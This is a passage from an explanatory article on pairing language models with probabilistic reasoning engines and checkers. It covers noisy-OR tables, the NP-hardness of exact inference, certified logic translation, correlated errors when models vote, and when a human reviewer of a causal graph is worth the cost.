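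If its two conditions hold, noisy-OR would replace the table for 17 yes-or-no causes with 17 strengths and a leak. Leaving out arrows saves even more. Without any structure, 56 yes-or-no variables would need about 72 quadrillion numbers. If no variable had more than three direct causes, their tables would have at most 56 × 8 = 448 rows in total.

Small tables don't guarantee a fast calculation, though. The computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact probability calculation in such networks is NP-hard, which means that a method that was always fast would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One way to see this is to turn a logic puzzle into a network:

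1. Make each unknown in the puzzle a fair coin flip.
2. Add a variable for each condition, which is true if the coin flips satisfy it.
3. Add a final variable that is true if every condition holds.

The final variable has a probability above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an engine that could always calculate that probability quickly could solve any such puzzle quickly. The calculation can be hard even if no variable in the network has more than three direct causes.

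The engine's running time depends on how the graph's variables are connected. For the storm, the engine adds up two cases, stormy and calm. In a chain or a tree, it can handle one variable at a time, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph. If the connections force it to consider 30 common causes together, it has to add up more than a billion combinations.

Noisy-OR can also speed up this step, but only if the engine uses it directly. *A New Look at Causal Independence* (2013) notes that the calculation remains intractable if the program first expands the rule into a full table. Instead, the engine can add one cause at a time and track whether anything has produced the effect so far. For 17 causes, that takes 17 tables of four rows each.

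Computing time hardly matters for a graph of one memo. No solver run in Beiser and colleagues' tests took more than 60 seconds. Computing time becomes a concern when a pipeline merges graphs from many documents and the variables that appear most often end up with dozens of causes.

### Why checked proofs are different

Pipelines resemble machine-checked mathematics, in which a language model writes a proof and a program such as Lean verifies every step. In both, a program guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises. But in mathematics the guarantee covers most of the work, because a theorem may take a few lines to state and many pages to prove. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean, but after that they don't need to trust the proof's author.

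In the factory problem, by contrast, the calculation takes only a few multiplications, and nearly everything that could go wrong is in the statement of the problem, meaning the variables, arrows, probabilities and combining rules. The engine guarantees only the calculation. No program can check the statement against the real plant, and a program can only partly check it against the text.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a model has translated an English sentence correctly into first-order logic. A program with hand-written grammar rules works out the sentence's possible readings, and a solver tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to any of them. If the system can't complete the search, it gives no verdict.

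They then used this check as a filter. Three small language models translated logic problems, and a program answered a question only if every sentence in it had a certified translation. The table compares this method with using the first translation that ran.

| Benchmark | Unchecked: correct, of all questions | Unchecked: correct, of those answered | Checked: correct, of all questions | Checked: correct, of those answered |
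|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

With the check, every answer given was right, but three quarters of the questions on ProofWriter went unanswered because a single uncertified sentence blocks the whole problem. Better translators would help, but the checker also gave no verdict on 22% of the ProofWriter translations known to be correct.

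These sentences are far simpler than those in a manager's memo. The check doesn't handle probabilities or general synonyms, so it wouldn't recognize "outage" as another word for "power cut". Many sentences also have more than one legitimate reading. Clark and Katz cite an audit that found this in up to 48% of sentences in some collections.

This ambiguity can matter for causal questions. "Both suppliers use a road that floods" could mean that they share one road or that each has its own. If they share a road, one flood cuts off both and leaves the plant with no backup, whereas with separate roads the second supplier may still get through. A checker that accepts any legitimate reading would accept either translation, and only someone who knows the roads can choose between them.

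### Choosing a design

For a single question about a short, explicit text, it makes sense to start with a strong reasoning model alone. Claude Opus 5.5 answered the fully specified double-counting cases almost perfectly, at about half a cent each. For a question like the overtime problem, a person could check the model's written calculation in a few minutes.

**Using a solver as an optional tool** suits problems with a large search or long arithmetic. The model reads the text itself and writes a program only for the part that needs one, so unstated common sense doesn't have to be translated into a formal language. But the model may skip the program when it needs one, or base it on a premise that nobody sees. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by translating each step of the model's reasoning into logic and identifying the premises that step uses, so that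 a reader can inspect them.

Building several graphs and taking a majority vote on each relation works well only if the graphs' errors are independent. With three independent graphs, the chance of getting all ten relations right rises from 60% to 93%. If all three graphs contain the same mistakes, it stays at 60%.

Models share many of their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people. Neither study tested causal graphs, but Vaidya and colleagues found that eight graphs from one model agreed closely even when they were wrong.

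Picking models that differ from one another helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduced wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, by at most 4.3 per 100 questions.

Voting can also become expensive. The method in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) asks a model repeatedly about every ordered pair of variables. With five repeats, the factory's nine variables take 360 calls, which cost about $2 at half a cent each. A graph with 56 variables takes 15,400 calls, which cost about $77. Voting is therefore best kept for small graphs and for finding disagreements that a person should look at, and the review is still needed when the graphs agree.

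Replacing that person with a second language model is risky, at least with small models. Clark and Katz had three small models judge pairs of a long sentence and a formula, and half of the formulas were wrong. The best one accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones.

A pipeline with **one graph, an engine and a human reviewer** is worth building when many questions depend on the same relations. In Cora, users can save a graph or build a template for a type of question, such as how a class of drugs affects a disease, and apply it to new cases. Written rules suit this design especially well because they are meant to be explicit and change slowly. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues translate policy documents into formal logic and check later statements against them. The reviewer still has to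 check how the pipeline translates each new question.

A manager with one question about tomorrow's shift would spend more time checking a graph than checking the answer. A company that plans overtime every morning would use the same graph 365 times a year, so an hour of checking by an engineer would average about ten seconds per answer. The engineer should check it again whenever the plant changes a supplier or replaces a machine, because the engine will otherwise keep calculating as if nothing had changed.
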